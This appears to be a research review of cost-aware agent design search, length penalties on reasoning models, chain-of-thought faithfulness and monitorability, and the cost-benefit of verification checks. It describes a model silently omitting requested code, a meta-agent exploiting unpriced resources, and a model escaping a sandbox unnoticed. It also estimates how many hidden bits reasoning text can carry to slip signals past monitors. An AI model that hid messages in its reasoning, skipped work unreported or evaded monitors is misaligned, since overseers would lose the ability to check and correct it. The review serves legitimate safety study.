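Testing both agents on the same tasks reduces the noise, and RoboPhD does this with the three agents it compares in each round. If two equally good agents get different results on a share *d* of tasks, the standard error of the difference is 100 · √(*d*/20).

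| Comparison of two equally accurate agents on 20 tasks | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| Separate batches | 12.6 points |
| Same batch, different results on 10 percent of tasks | 7.1 points |
| Same batch, different results on 2 percent of tasks | 3.2 points |
| Same batch, always the same results | 0 points |

The noise is therefore smallest between near-copies, such as an agent and the same agent with one added check that rarely changes the answer. If an honest agent and a schemer behaved identically on every test task, accuracy would contribute no noise, and any measured difference in cost could determine which one the search selects.

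RoboPhD also ranks agents by which one scores higher in each round, so even a small penalty matters when two agents would otherwise tie. On tasks marked right or wrong, two equally accurate agents that differ on 10 percent of tasks tie in about 30 percent of 20-task batches. If only one agent exceeds the target, even by 2 percent, the penalty makes it lose those ties, and it wins about 35 percent of rounds to its rival's 65 percent. This effect mostly disappears on the paper-finding task, where scores can take any value from 0 to 1 and exact ties should be rare.

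These odds assume that the search measures costs accurately, which a single batch may not allow. If the cost of RoboPhD's agents varies between runs as much as Qian and colleagues found, by 25.6 percent, the average over 20 tasks has a standard error of about

25.6/√20 ≈ 5.7 percent.

That is almost three times the 2 percent overspend, so a tie may go to the more expensive agent by luck.

More rounds reduce the error, since RoboPhD combines results over time. The winning DS-1000 agent took part in 17 rounds. If all its batches had been independent, the error would have fallen from 7.1 points to about 1.7, still more than the one-point penalty.

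These numbers give a rough idea of how much pressure a schemer would face. In the example from the speed argument, scheming adds 500 steps to a 20,000-step task, or 2.5 percent. If each step were a token and the agent already used its whole allowance, RoboPhD would deduct 1.25 points. If the agent used less than about 97 percent of its allowance before scheming, RoboPhD would deduct nothing. Robeyns and colleagues' coding agent has no such allowance, but 20 cents counts as much as one percentage point of accuracy, so 500 tokens at GPT-5.5's output price would lower its score by less than a tenth of a point.

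### Unpriced resources in RoboPhD

Two incidents with RoboPhD on the paper-finding task show how a cost-aware search can use more of a resource that its cost measure leaves out. For most queries, an agent submits each paper with quoted passages, and a language model judge decides from those passages whether the paper is relevant. Borthwick counts the agent's own model calls toward its cost, but not the judge's.

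In an early run, longer passages raised the score, so the evidence grew to an average of 1,257 characters per paper, and a tenth of the papers came with about 4,700 characters or more. The judge became more expensive to run, but the agent incurred no penalty. Borthwick then announced a limit of 2,500 characters and cut off anything beyond it. In the next comparable run, the average fell to 840 characters, and the evolved agent trimmed its own evidence at 2,400.

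Judging an agent can cost more than running it. When the benchmark's operators scored one finished agent, its model calls cost about $74 and the judge's cost about $204. RoboPhD had worked to keep the agent's cost per query under a target, but the agent's calls made up only about a quarter of the evaluation's total cost.

The other resource was time, which was limited to 30 minutes per query. The instructions added that Borthwick didn't expect the limit to matter. The meta-agent then wrote agents that made repeated slow calls to the paper database, and one of them lost 21 points because queries timed out. Borthwick deleted the remark but kept the limit.

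The meta-agent's own working time followed a similar pattern. Borthwick capped each design session at 60 minutes but hadn't told the meta-agent about the limit, because earlier sessions had averaged between 8 and 25 minutes. With a newer model as the meta-agent, the first ten sessions averaged 38 minutes, and one reached the limit and crashed the run. After Borthwick added a single line stating the limit, the remaining sessions averaged 10 minutes.

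In each of these incidents, the meta-agent was following its instruction to raise the score, and none involved deception. The score left out the judge's bill and the elapsed time. Borthwick notes that the formula could include time through a second term, which would penalize only time above its own free allowance. A developer could add the judge's bill in the same way. Reasoning inside a forward pass would be harder to include, because neither the token bill nor the elapsed time separates it from the rest of the model's work.

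## Effects of length penalties on the reasoning of trained models

A cost-aware design search can cut calls to a model or change its instructions, but it leaves the weights frozen, so the model's reasoning habits stay the same. Training can change those habits. Some developers train reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, with a length penalty that reduces the reward for longer output. Experiments on these penalties are the closest available evidence of how penalizing longer reasoning affects the reasoning itself.

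The experiments test how well the written reasoning still reveals what drove the answer. None measures whether a length penalty makes deceptive goals less common.

### How a length penalty works

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, trained two small models that DeepSeek had distilled from its larger R1 model, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. For each of 3,200 math problems, the model wrote eight solutions, and each solution earned the reward

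*R* = correct · (1 − α · σ((length − mean)/SD)).

Here "correct" is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the mean and standard deviation (SD) come from the lengths of the correct solutions to the same problem. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Because the penalty can't exceed α, which is below 1, a correct answer of any length gets a positive reward, while every wrong answer gets 0.

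Suppose one correct solution is a standard deviation shorter than average and another is a standard deviation longer. With α at 0.4, their rewards are 0.89 and 0.71. A correct answer always gets a higher reward than a wrong one, but a shorter style of reasoning can still get a higher average reward than a longer one while being wrong more often. If the mean and standard deviation stay fixed, this is possible as long as the shorter style is right at least 79 percent as often as the longer one. With α at 0.1, it has to be right at least 95 percent as often.

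Results for the 7B model follow that pattern. MATH500 contains fairly hard math problems, GSM8K contains grade-school problems, and AIME 2024 is a competition for strong high-school students.

| Training | MATH500 | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,086 tokens, 93.2% | 1,547 tokens, 92.0% | 12,837 tokens, 56.3% |
| α = 0 | 3,416 tokens, 92.7% | 1,271 tokens, 92.6% | 11,800 tokens, 54.1% |
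| α = 0.1 | 2,568 tokens, 91.0% | 528 tokens, 90.3% | 10,802 tokens, 53.0% |
| α = 0.4 | 1,678 tokens, 84.4% | 133 tokens, 83.6% | 8,798 tokens, 49.9% |

The second row is the fair comparison for the rows below it, because training shortened the answers even without a penalty. This happened because the software divided each solution's training signal by its length. Relative to that row, the strongest penalty cut token use by 90 percent on grade-school problems but only 25 percent on the competition problems.

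Much of the reasoning that the length penalty removed on easy problems was unnecessary. Asked for 1 + 1, the original 7B model wrote more than a page, counting apples and fingers, trying a number line and referring to the axioms of arithmetic. After training with α at 0.4, it identified the two numbers, added them and stopped. Some trimming may even improve accuracy, since *When More Is Less* found that accuracy typically rises with reasoning length at first and then falls.

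One technical choice can make the penalty much stronger than its coefficient suggests. Many training methods rescale the rewards for each problem by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. If all eight solutions are correct, the rewards lie between 1 − α and 1. If they spread evenly over that range, the shortest solution gets a rescaled reward of

(1 − (1 − α/2)) / (α/√12) = √3.

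If the rewards for a group of sampled answers are divided by their standard deviation, the penalty coefficient α cancels out whenever every answer is correct, so a tiny length penalty affects training as strongly as a large one. Arora and Zanette tried this rescaling, saw both length and accuracy fall sharply, and left it out. A very small cost penalty can likewise decide between two equally accurate designs in a design search, but here the effect acts on the model's weights at every training step.

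They also proved that, in an idealized setting, the model with the highest average reward gives the shortest correct response to every problem. If the model can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, that response is the bare answer. The actual training ended after 100 steps, well short of this point, but the proof shows that the reward gives no credit for an explanation.

### The hint test

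Researchers commonly test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by asking it a multiple-choice question, then repeating the question with a hint, such as a Stanford professor's opinion that the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the reasoning counts as faithful if it reflects the hint's influence.

Arora and Zanette ran a test of this kind, searching the text for keywords such as "Stanford" and "professor", and reported that faithfulness fell as the penalty grew. In early 2026, two other researchers reran the test on the same trained models and got results within the original margin of error for all but one model. When they changed the definition of faithfulness, they found that faithfulness rose as the penalty grew.

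They objected that a keyword search counts sentences like "the professor thinks it's C, but I should reason independently" as faithful. Such a sentence misleads readers if the model then answers C after choosing something else without the hint. The two researchers had a language model judge each text and count it as faithful only if it used the hint as a reason for the answer. By this standard, faithfulness rose with the penalty for every type of hint they tried.

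Placing the hint at the beginning, middle or end of the prompt also gave quite different rates, and reproducing the original numbers required trying several positions. Rates from different versions of the test therefore can't be compared directly.

They also trained two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B, with the same reward formula and about 2,400 of the same math problems. They measured faithfulness on 5,000 general-knowledge questions and compared it with how much the penalty had shortened the models' output on math problems. Faithfulness rose roughly linearly as that output got shorter. They couldn't test whether the trend continues much below 15 percent of the original length, because they were unable to shorten output that far without damaging the model's abilities.

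Part of the increase in faithfulness came from the penalty making short answers more common, since the original model's short answers were already more faithful. To measure this effect, the researchers took the original Qwen3-4B's faithfulness at each length and calculated what its overall rate would be if its answers were as short as the trained model's. The shift in length accounted for about 41 percent of the increase under the strongest penalty. The other 59 percent came from higher faithfulness among answers of the same length, which the researchers couldn't explain.

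In a second test, the researchers showed the model its own reasoning and asked whether the hint had been a significant input. They also asked it to confirm that it had not relied on the hint, so that a habit of saying yes wouldn't affect the score. When the original reasoning had mentioned the hint, the penalized model admitted the hint's influence more often than the unpenalized model did. It did so even when reading the unpenalized model's reasoning, so clearer text alone didn't explain the difference.

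The dependence test seems better for finding out why a model answered as it did. However, it concerns an influence that appears openly in the prompt and that the model has no particular reason to hide, whereas a scheming model would have a reason to hide what influenced it.

### Shortcuts

The same penalty made Qwen3-4B take shortcuts. In one task, the researchers gave it a text of about 2,500 tokens containing a single misspelling, "independant", and asked for the number of errors. The original model answered correctly 94 percent of the time, usually by checking the text word by word. After 100 training steps with α at 0.4, it answered correctly 84 percent of the time. In half of the failures, it had checked whole paragraphs at once and found no errors.

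With about 100 attempts per model, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.94 · 0.06/100 + 0.84 · 0.16/100) ≈ 4.4 percentage points,

so a 10-point drop is probably real but could be considerably smaller. The model picked the quick method at the start of its reasoning, before it had written much, so training had changed its plan for the task as well as its wording. It could still do the careful check. When the prompt told it to work step by step, it went back to reading each word.

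Arora and Zanette's models also reconsidered less, backtracking an average of 6.39 times per MATH500 solution, down from 19.14. Shorter solutions leave fewer chances to backtrack, but in the later experiments the frequency of "wait" per token also dropped during training. Among correct solutions to the same problem, the longest tended to contain "wait" more often than the shortest, so rewarding brevity also rewarded models for second-guessing themselves less. When the first attempt was right, second-guessing had added tokens without changing the answer.

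On one coding task, a heavily penalized Qwen3-4B took a shortcut that its reasoning didn't reveal. The model had to turn one method of a program into a standalone function and return the complete program. It wrote the new function correctly, but often stopped copying when it reached the place where the old method had been, leaving out everything after it. None of the missing code needed changes. When the researchers reordered the program so that a later method did need editing, performance recovered completely.

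They saw this as mild laziness because the model still did the part that took thought. But the user had asked for the whole program, and a language model reading the chain of thought couldn't tell that the code would be incomplete. So a model can become more open about hints without disclosing the work it skips.

### Three kinds of length pressure

Both of these studies used one reward formula. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared three, on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B:

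- ThinkPrune cuts off every solution at a fixed number of tokens and then checks whether it is correct. Solutions that already fit feel no pressure.
- L1 puts a target length in the prompt and rewards correct − α · |target − length|, so it penalizes solutions that are too short as well as those that are too long. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested its models with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens.
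- GLP, a group length penalty, compares solutions to the same problem. The shortest gets a length score of 0.5 and the longest gets −0.5. A correct solution can gain or lose by its length, while a wrong one can only lose.

With three L1 targets per model, this gave 15 trained settings to compare with the originals. All the training used competition math.

Their faithfulness test asks whether the reasoning helps someone predict what the model will do next. A predictor, itself a language model, sees a question and the tested model's answer, and guesses how that model will answer a similar question. It then guesses again after reading the reasoning behind the first answer. If *a*₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the reasoning and *a*₁ its accuracy with it, the score is

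(*a*₁ − *a*₀)/(1 − *a*₀).

For the original Qwen3-8B, reading the reasoning raised accuracy from 68.3 to 77.8 percent, which is 29.8 percent of the possible improvement. The questions included whether a patient has diabetes and which group of people a self-driving car should spare.

The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. On Olmo3-7B, L1 shortened the reasoning by about 70 percent and lowered the score from 38.4 to around 21 percent, while ThinkPrune shortened it by 29 percent without lowering the score. GLP shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65 percent and raised the score to 33.1 percent.

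Most of the losses came from less consistent answers. If a model gives the same answer to a question only 60 percent of the time, nobody can predict its answer more than 60 percent of the time, however good its explanation. Across the 15 settings, changes in the score correlated more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46).

On the diabetes questions, the original Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and for only 1 percent of the others, and it named glucose as the deciding factor in its reasoning. After L1 training with the middle target, it predicted diabetes in 91 percent of samples for patients with diabetic levels, about half for those with prediabetic levels and a quarter for those with normal levels. It still named prediabetic glucose as the main risk. Its explanation had hardly changed, but its predictions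 no longer matched it, and its faithfulness score fell from 76.7 to 11.8.

The reasoning text itself also became somewhat less useful for prediction when a small change to the question reversed the model's answer. Even before training, reading the reasoning in these cases made predictions 2 to 3 points less accurate than guessing without it. After training, accuracy fell by another 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings.

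### Detecting an influence from the text

Monitorability is narrower than faithfulness and concerns only whether a monitor can detect a particular behavior. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute defines it more broadly, as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Lewis-Lim and colleagues gave their monitor only the written reasoning and asked whether a cue in the prompt had influenced the answer.

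Their score corrects for answers that would have matched the cue anyway. Suppose a model picks the cued answer 20 percent of the time without the cue and 60 percent with it. The cue then explains at least

(0.6 − 0.2)/0.6 = 2/3

of the cued answers, so a good monitor should flag at least two thirds of them. If it flags half, its detection rate is 0.5/(2/3) = 0.75. The score multiplies this by the geometric mean of two rates of correctly raising no alarm, one for prompts without the cue and one for cued prompts where the model answered differently. If both are 0.9, the score is 0.75 · 0.9 = 0.675. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0.

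The score also depends on how capable the monitor is. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* separately examines whether some agents are harder to monitor and whether better monitors extract more information from the same evidence. Lewis-Lim and colleagues used the same monitor throughout, so the differences they found come from the trained models.

One set of cues, such as a profile or browsing history showing the user's political views, revealed what the user wanted to hear. With these cues, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, even with reasoning up to 70 percent shorter. The shortest reasoning texts still began by summarizing the user's views and relating the answer to them.

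The other cues, used on 150 medical questions, were misleading claims that most colleagues, or most doctors, favored a particular wrong answer. Scores fell by 0.1 or less in most settings. But with the smallest L1 target, every model's score fell by more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

The two models' reasoning obscured the cue's influence in different ways. Qwen3-8B's reasoning did not mention the cue in 6 percent of the cued answers before training, compared with 40 percent after training with the smallest target. Qwen3-4B's reasoning more often mentioned the cue but presented it as agreeing with a medical argument the model had reached by itself, a pattern that rose from 11 to 37 percent. A keyword search for the cue would have counted this reasoning as faithful.

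How far training had shortened a model's reasoning from its original length was the better predictor of these losses. Length alone didn't predict them, since Olmo3-7B with the smallest L1 target wrote more than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, yet it scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83.

Some penalized models also followed the medical cues more often. GLP raised the effect of the "most doctors" cue on Olmo3-7B from 25 to 39 percentage points. In the flattery tests, training rarely changed the size of the effect, and the larger changes were all decreases.

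### Why the results disagree

Lewis-Lim and colleagues recount that two earlier studies, each using a single penalty, reached different conclusions. *Reasoning under pressure* (MacDermott and colleagues, 2025) penalized the number of words and found no consistent effect on monitorability. *Aligned, orthogonal or in-conflict* (Kaufmann and colleagues, 2026) predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability and confirmed this on toy tasks, with a penalty on reasoning above a fixed length.

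| Length pressure | Models | What the test looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative to other correct answers | DeepSeek distilled models, 1.5B and 7B | Words from the hint | Fell |
| Same formula | DeepSeek distilled 7B, Qwen3-4B, Nemotron-Nano-8B | Hint used as a reason | Rose |
| Number of words | Not compared here | Signs a monitor can detect | No consistent change |
| Length above a threshold | Models on toy tasks | Signs a monitor can detect | Fell |
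| ThinkPrune, L1 and GLP | Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Olmo3-7B | Help in predicting other answers | Fell in 11 of 15 settings |
| ThinkPrune, L1 and GLP | Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Olmo3-7B | Signs of flattery or medical bias | Mostly unchanged, except under the tightest L1 target |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the measure is defined. The keyword test and the dependence test gave opposite trends on the same trained models, so neither the penalty nor the models can account for that reversal. Similarly, Qwen3-4B became more open about hints under Arora and Zanette's formula, while a version of it became harder to predict under GLP, which also compares each solution with others to the same problem. Lewis-Lim and colleagues attribute about 80 percent of the drop in predictability to inconsistent answers. A model can admit that a hint swayed it and still give different answers from one try to the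 next.

Inconsistency could also distort the hint test, because some switches to the hinted answer happen by chance, and a faithful explanation of those switches wouldn't mention the hint. But if the penalty made chance switches more common, measured faithfulness should have fallen, so inconsistency is unlikely to explain the rise.

The effect also depends on the type of penalty and the model. ThinkPrune leaves short solutions alone and reduced prediction scores the least, while L1 can force any solution toward 512 tokens. GLP raised the prediction score by 3.3 points on Qwen3-8B but lowered it by 8.4 points on Olmo3-7B and 9.5 on Qwen3-4B.

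The effect of model size is harder to assess. The main experiments used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the two researchers who reran the hint test considered the 1.5B model too weak to be informative. Qwen3-8B held up better than Qwen3-4B, but their developer also trained them differently. None of these studies tested a model close to the strongest ones in use.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also did not test agents on long tasks. They considered SHADE-Arena, a benchmark that gives an agent a hidden harmful task alongside its ordinary work and checks whether a monitor notices, but even models with 32 billion parameters couldn't complete its tasks reliably enough to evaluate. Pursuing a hidden task would be closer to scheming than using a professor's hint, although the agent would still be following an instruction and not a goal of its own.

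### Less evidence or less room to hide

Length penalties could make monitoring harder by removing the evidence a monitor needs, and the length of that evidence varies a lot. A model can admit in one sentence that a user's opinion influenced its answer, but it may need thousands of tokens to explain a difficult diagnosis. This fits Lewis-Lim and colleagues' finding that flattery stayed visible in very short reasoning but the medical cues did not.

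On the other hand, a longer text has more room for hidden messages. Suppose a model can choose between two equally natural phrasings once every ten tokens and hides one bit in each choice. It can then hide 400 bits in 4,000 tokens but only 40 bits in 400. A tenfold cut in length would therefore stop the model from passing on a long plan, but it could still send a prearranged signal, because 40 bits are enough to pick one of about a trillion messages agreed in advance.

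A length penalty can also create new codes. A model rewarded only for correct answers has no direct incentive to keep or drop good grammar, and reasoning models mostly keep the grammar they learned from human text. A length penalty encourages them to drop it, since abbreviations and private shorthand save tokens. In MacDermott and colleagues' experiment, models learned to get around the word-count penalty by reasoning in Chinese. Chinese puts no spaces between words, so a simple word counter may have counted fewer words. In the examples Arora and Zanette published, the models they trained with a penalty still wrote readable English.

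*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) collects findings on what happens when developers penalize specific content in a model's reasoning. Models penalized for particular strings learned to encode what they had been writing, and those penalized for signs of cheating went on cheating with innocent-looking text. A length penalty doesn't target any particular content, so it penalizes an incriminating sentence as much as a harmless one of the same length, and the incriminating sentence disappears only if the model can do without it.

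Rewarding models for longer reasoning doesn't reliably make them easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) compared a method for training monitorable reasoning with a simple reward of 0.01 per reasoning token. On a set of programming problems, a monitor's recall (the share of cases it caught) was about a tenth as high with the length reward as with the method, at the same average length. On safety benchmarks, the method improved monitorability with shorter reasoning, while the length reward did not improve it. In another setting, the length reward produced long, repetitive descriptions of procedure. It was competitive in only one of the settings tested.

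These results weaken the argument that brevity must destroy evidence, since the extra tokens often contained none. They also don't support brevity as a safety measure. Developers who want readable reasoning apparently have to reward something more specific than length. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warn in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that monitorability may be fragile, and they ask developers to consider how their training decisions affect it.

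Reasoning can mislead without any such pressure. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* examined grade-school math with no monitor to evade and no reward for how the reasoning looked. Correct answers still often came with invalid steps, and more often on harder problems. A penalized model's bad explanations therefore have to be compared with those the model gave before the penalty.

### Reasoning without writing

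Monitors that read a model's reasoning are most likely to work when a task is too hard for the model to solve without writing out its steps. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites evidence that models struggle to evade monitors on such tasks. It also cites a mathematical bound on how much step-by-step computation a transformer, the usual kind of language model, can do without writing it down. A length penalty rewards models for doing more of their computation unwritten, up to that limit.

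The capacity has grown quickly. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported on the AI Security Institute's tests of leading models before release. Many properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, math problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Deciding to behave well during training, which Carlsmith guessed might take ten steps, could be well within reach of such a model.

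The institute also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. This counts against brevity, because shorter reasoning gives a model fewer chances to include the content by mistake. However, the tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models leave content out unprompted.

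Some developers want models to reason without any text. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes latent reasoning, in which a model passes along its intermediate steps as lists of numbers instead of words. The motive, as with length penalties, is to reduce cost. A penalty on output tokens would favor such a model, and a monitor would have no written steps to read.

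A monitor that could not rely on a model's reasoning could still review its actions. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes monitors that review both. To test how well actions work as evidence on their own, the institute had a monitor watch only the actions of models told to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what they can reach. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards turned off, escaped unnoticed in 45 percent of the runs in which it tried. It refused to try in 64 percent of all runs. Earlier models had stayed below 15 percent. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

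## When a verification step is worth its cost to the search

Checking an agent's actions can catch mistakes that its written reasoning doesn't reveal. A search that penalizes token use or latency keeps the check only if it raises the measured score by more than the penalty for running it.

### The keep-or-drop condition

Suppose a design gets a share *e* of its tasks wrong without the check. The check flags a share *d* of the wrong answers, and the agent repairs a share *r* of those. The check also flags a share *f* of the correct answers by mistake, and the agent spoils a share *h* of those while trying to fix them. If the check adds *c* dollars per task and the search treats a dollar as worth β correct answers, it keeps the check when

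*e* · *d* · *r* − (1 − *e*) · *f* · *h* > β · *c*.

For example, design B, the coding agent without its test run, fails 26 percent of its tasks. If tests flagged 60 percent of the wrong answers and the agent repaired half of those, it would fix 7.8 answers per 100 tasks. If the tests also flagged a tenth of the 74 correct answers and the agent spoiled a quarter of those, it would lose 1.85. The net gain is 5.95 points, almost exactly design A's lead over B, so at 4 cents per task the break-even rate is again about 1.5 correct answers per dollar. If a design stays below RoboPhD's target price, the search keeps any check with a positive net gain.

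The cost *c* includes the revisions that a check triggers. If one check costs *k* and one revision costs *m*, then

*c* = *k* + *m* · [*e* · *d* + (1 − *e*) · *f*].

*Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes checks that run in 22 to 25 milliseconds without calling a language model, so most of the added tokens come from the model revising its reasoning afterwards. Verification can also reduce total token use. *Opt-Verifier* (2026), a system that turns written problems into mathematical optimization models, uses roughly 300 to 660 tokens on each of its two verification stages and saves more than that later by catching errors early. A search that penalizes token use would keep such a check even if it had no effect on accuracy.

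Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, derive a related rule for a pipeline in which each step can inherit an error from the step before. A more thorough check is worth using if

added cost ≤ λ · (1 − *g*) · μ · (added catch rate),

where λ is the penalty for a wrong output, μ the chance that the step's input is already wrong and *g* the chance that the step makes a new error. The factor 1 − *g* appears because catching an inherited error doesn't help if the step then makes another. The model assumes that agents fix every error they catch and never spoil correct work, and its main tests use simulated data.

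Their equations also show why the position of a check matters. Suppose a pipeline has 20 steps and each makes a new error 5 percent of the time. Without checks, the final output is wrong 64 percent of the time. A single check before the last step that catches half of the inherited errors reduces this to 35 percent. Adding the same check before all the earlier steps reduces it to just under 10 percent. A search with a moderate cost penalty would probably keep the late check and drop most of the early ones, because together they remove only 25 points of error, compared with 30 for the late check alone.

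### Detection and repair in practice

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured most of these quantities for ten models working through a command line. For each run, they found when the agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt the computer's state at that moment and graded it with the benchmark's official tests. They then compared the grade with the result of the agent's own checks.

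The agents checked their solutions in 99.5 percent of cases. The first round of checks exposed 61 percent of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired 49 percent of those. Since 68 percent of first solutions were wrong, these repairs were worth

0.681 · 0.614 · 0.494 ≈ 0.207,

or about 21 percentage points. About 90 percent of correct solutions passed. Even if the agents had spoiled all the rest, they would have lost only about 3 points. Accuracy actually rose by 25 points between the first solution and the last, probably because the agents also fixed some errors that the first round had missed. A pass was still weak evidence, since only 52 percent of the solutions that passed were correct.

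The value of a check also depends on which model acts on it. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, detected 70 percent of its wrong solutions but repaired only 24 percent of those, for a gain of about 15 points. GPT-5.5 detected 50 percent and repaired 75 percent of those, for a gain of about 19 points, even though it started with far fewer errors. Switching models during a search therefore changes the value of every check in the design.

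None of these agents had instructions to verify their work, so a design search that deletes such an instruction may save tokens without stopping the model from checking. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) varied how much four models checked their work by encouraging or discouraging the writing of new test files. The models started or stopped writing tests as requested on 37 to 93 percent of tasks. The number of tasks solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, and no difference was statistically significant, but token use or the number of model calls changed substantially for three of the four models. A search that penalizes token use or model calls would pick whichever prompt used fewer.

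The tests may have helped so little because they were poor at detecting errors. Across five models, the test files contained more statements that print values than statements that check them, and a printed value reveals an error only if the model notices that it is wrong. With 500 tasks, a real gain of a point or two would also be hard to distinguish from chance.

How a check looks for errors can matter more than how much evidence it gathers. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to split a dinner bill. The agent can confirm the amount and the guest list but still miss a message in which one guest canceled. With the paper's method, BlackSwan, the agent lists specific ways an action could be wrong before it gathers any evidence, then tests each one without changing anything.

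On a difficult set of tasks in simulated phone apps, the agent completed 58 percent without verification, 64 percent with ACCORD, a method that looks for confirmation, and 85 percent with BlackSwan. BlackSwan rejected the last action in 21 percent of failed tasks and 3 percent of successful ones, whereas ACCORD was more likely to reject it in successful tasks (4 percent) than in failed ones (2 percent). With a much smaller model, ACCORD lowered completion on the standard tasks from 23 to 15 percent. Oh and colleagues had to rebuild ACCORD from its published description, which may have put it at some disadvantage.

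### The cost of checking every step

Verification often multiplies an agent's token use. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) found that adding planning and verification to tool-using agents multiplied model calls by 1.6 to 2.2 and token use by 2.0 to 2.8. Tokens grew faster than calls because each call had to process a longer history. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) lists further burdens when the check involves running code: waiting times of seconds to minutes, test logs that the model has to read, and the upkeep of a working software environment.

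*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy et al., 2026) compares ways to limit this overhead on 500 software-repair tasks. At a verified step, the agent proposes several actions and a verifier picks one. The final system uses a small trained model to score the agent's proposed action and requests alternatives only if the score is low, which happened at under 4 percent of steps.

The last column of the table shows the minimum value a correct answer must have for the check to be worth running, as a multiple of the cost of one unverified run.

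| What the verifier checks | Change in tasks solved | Total cost | Break-even value of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | +0.7 points | 2.16× | 166 runs |
| Every fifth step | −0.5 points | 1.39× | None |
| Closing steps only | +1.1 points | 1.29× | 26 runs |
| Low-scoring steps, MiniMax-M2.7 | +1.7 points | 1.09× | 5 runs |
| Low-scoring steps, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +1.7 points | 1.13× | 8 runs |

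The accuracy differences in the first three rows could be due to chance, since each comes from a single run through the tasks and the unverified agent's results varied by more than a point. The cost differences are much larger. If a correct answer is worth 20 runs, a search that took these results at face value would stop verifying every step but still verify low-scoring ones. Zou and colleagues also leave out the small verifier's computation, which understates the costs in the last two rows.

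Verification can save money by preventing an agent's mistakes, but Zou and colleagues found that it didn't save enough to justify verifying every step. At typical prices, they calculate that verifying every step would pay for itself only if it shortened runs by 42 to 66 percent, depending on the cost of the verifier. The largest reduction they observed was 19 percent. If the agent verified only 5 percent of steps, a reduction of 3 to 9 percent would be enough.

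Verification can also interfere with the agent's work. When Zou and colleagues told the agent that a verifier would choose among its proposals and asked for varied alternatives, its solve rate fell by 5.3 points and its cost rose to 1.4 times the original. These instructions changed when the agent switched from exploring the code to editing it, and the verifier's choices didn't make up for the disruption.

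BlackSwan shows that an expensive check can be worthwhile if it improves results enough. On the three models where it helped most, it cost 1.5 to 9.4 times as much as the unverified agent. For the model that rose from 58 to 85 percent, the check would break even at the highest multiple if each additional completed task were worth only about 32 unverified runs. BlackSwan added just 6 points to a stronger model that already completed 77.5 percent of tasks, because there were fewer errors to fix.

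### Too few checks, aimed at the wrong item

An agent with a limited number of checks has to choose where to use them. Its detection rate *d* is the chance that it checks the item that contains the error times the chance that it then recognizes the error.

Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, separated these two factors. An agent received six short memories from earlier work and could look up the original records behind two of them. One memory contained a restriction against repeating a certain kind of discount, but a newer record had withdrawn it. Agents looked up this memory's record about one time in five and followed the outdated restriction about three times in four. In the main experiment, all 32 agents that chose to look it up followed the newer record.

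When Nakayashiki redirected one of the two lookups to the outdated memory, correct decisions rose by 61 to 89 percentage points across seven runs. That required knowing which memory was outdated, but a one-sentence instruction to prefer memories that state a limit on a possible action worked just as well in one version of the scenario, raising correct decisions from 16 of 150 to all 150. A design search could add such a sentence with almost no increase in tokens or latency and gain more than it would from many extra checks.

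A search that adds or removes one check at a time could miss improvements that require adding several at once. With one, two, three and four lookups, the agents reached the critical record in 5, 17, 42 and 89 percent of cases. Suppose every task contains such a memory, agents always act on what they find, and the search deducts 15 points for each lookup. Starting from one lookup, the search would reject a second because it gains only 12 points, even though going straight to four would gain more than 80 points for an added penalty of 45. A search that started with four would keep them all, since removing one would lose 47 points.

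These numbers apply only when a memory is outdated, and Nakayashiki did not measure how often that happens in practice. When the restriction was still valid, looking it up changed decisions by at most 2 points in the main experiments. If every sample task in a search has up-to-date memories, the lookups add cost but barely raise the score.

### Errors that the scorer doesn't count

The condition so far assumes that the scorer recognizes every error the check repairs. If it would have counted only a share *v* of those errors as failures, the search keeps the check when

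*v* · *e* · *d* · *r* − (1 − *e*) · *f* · *h* > β · *c*.

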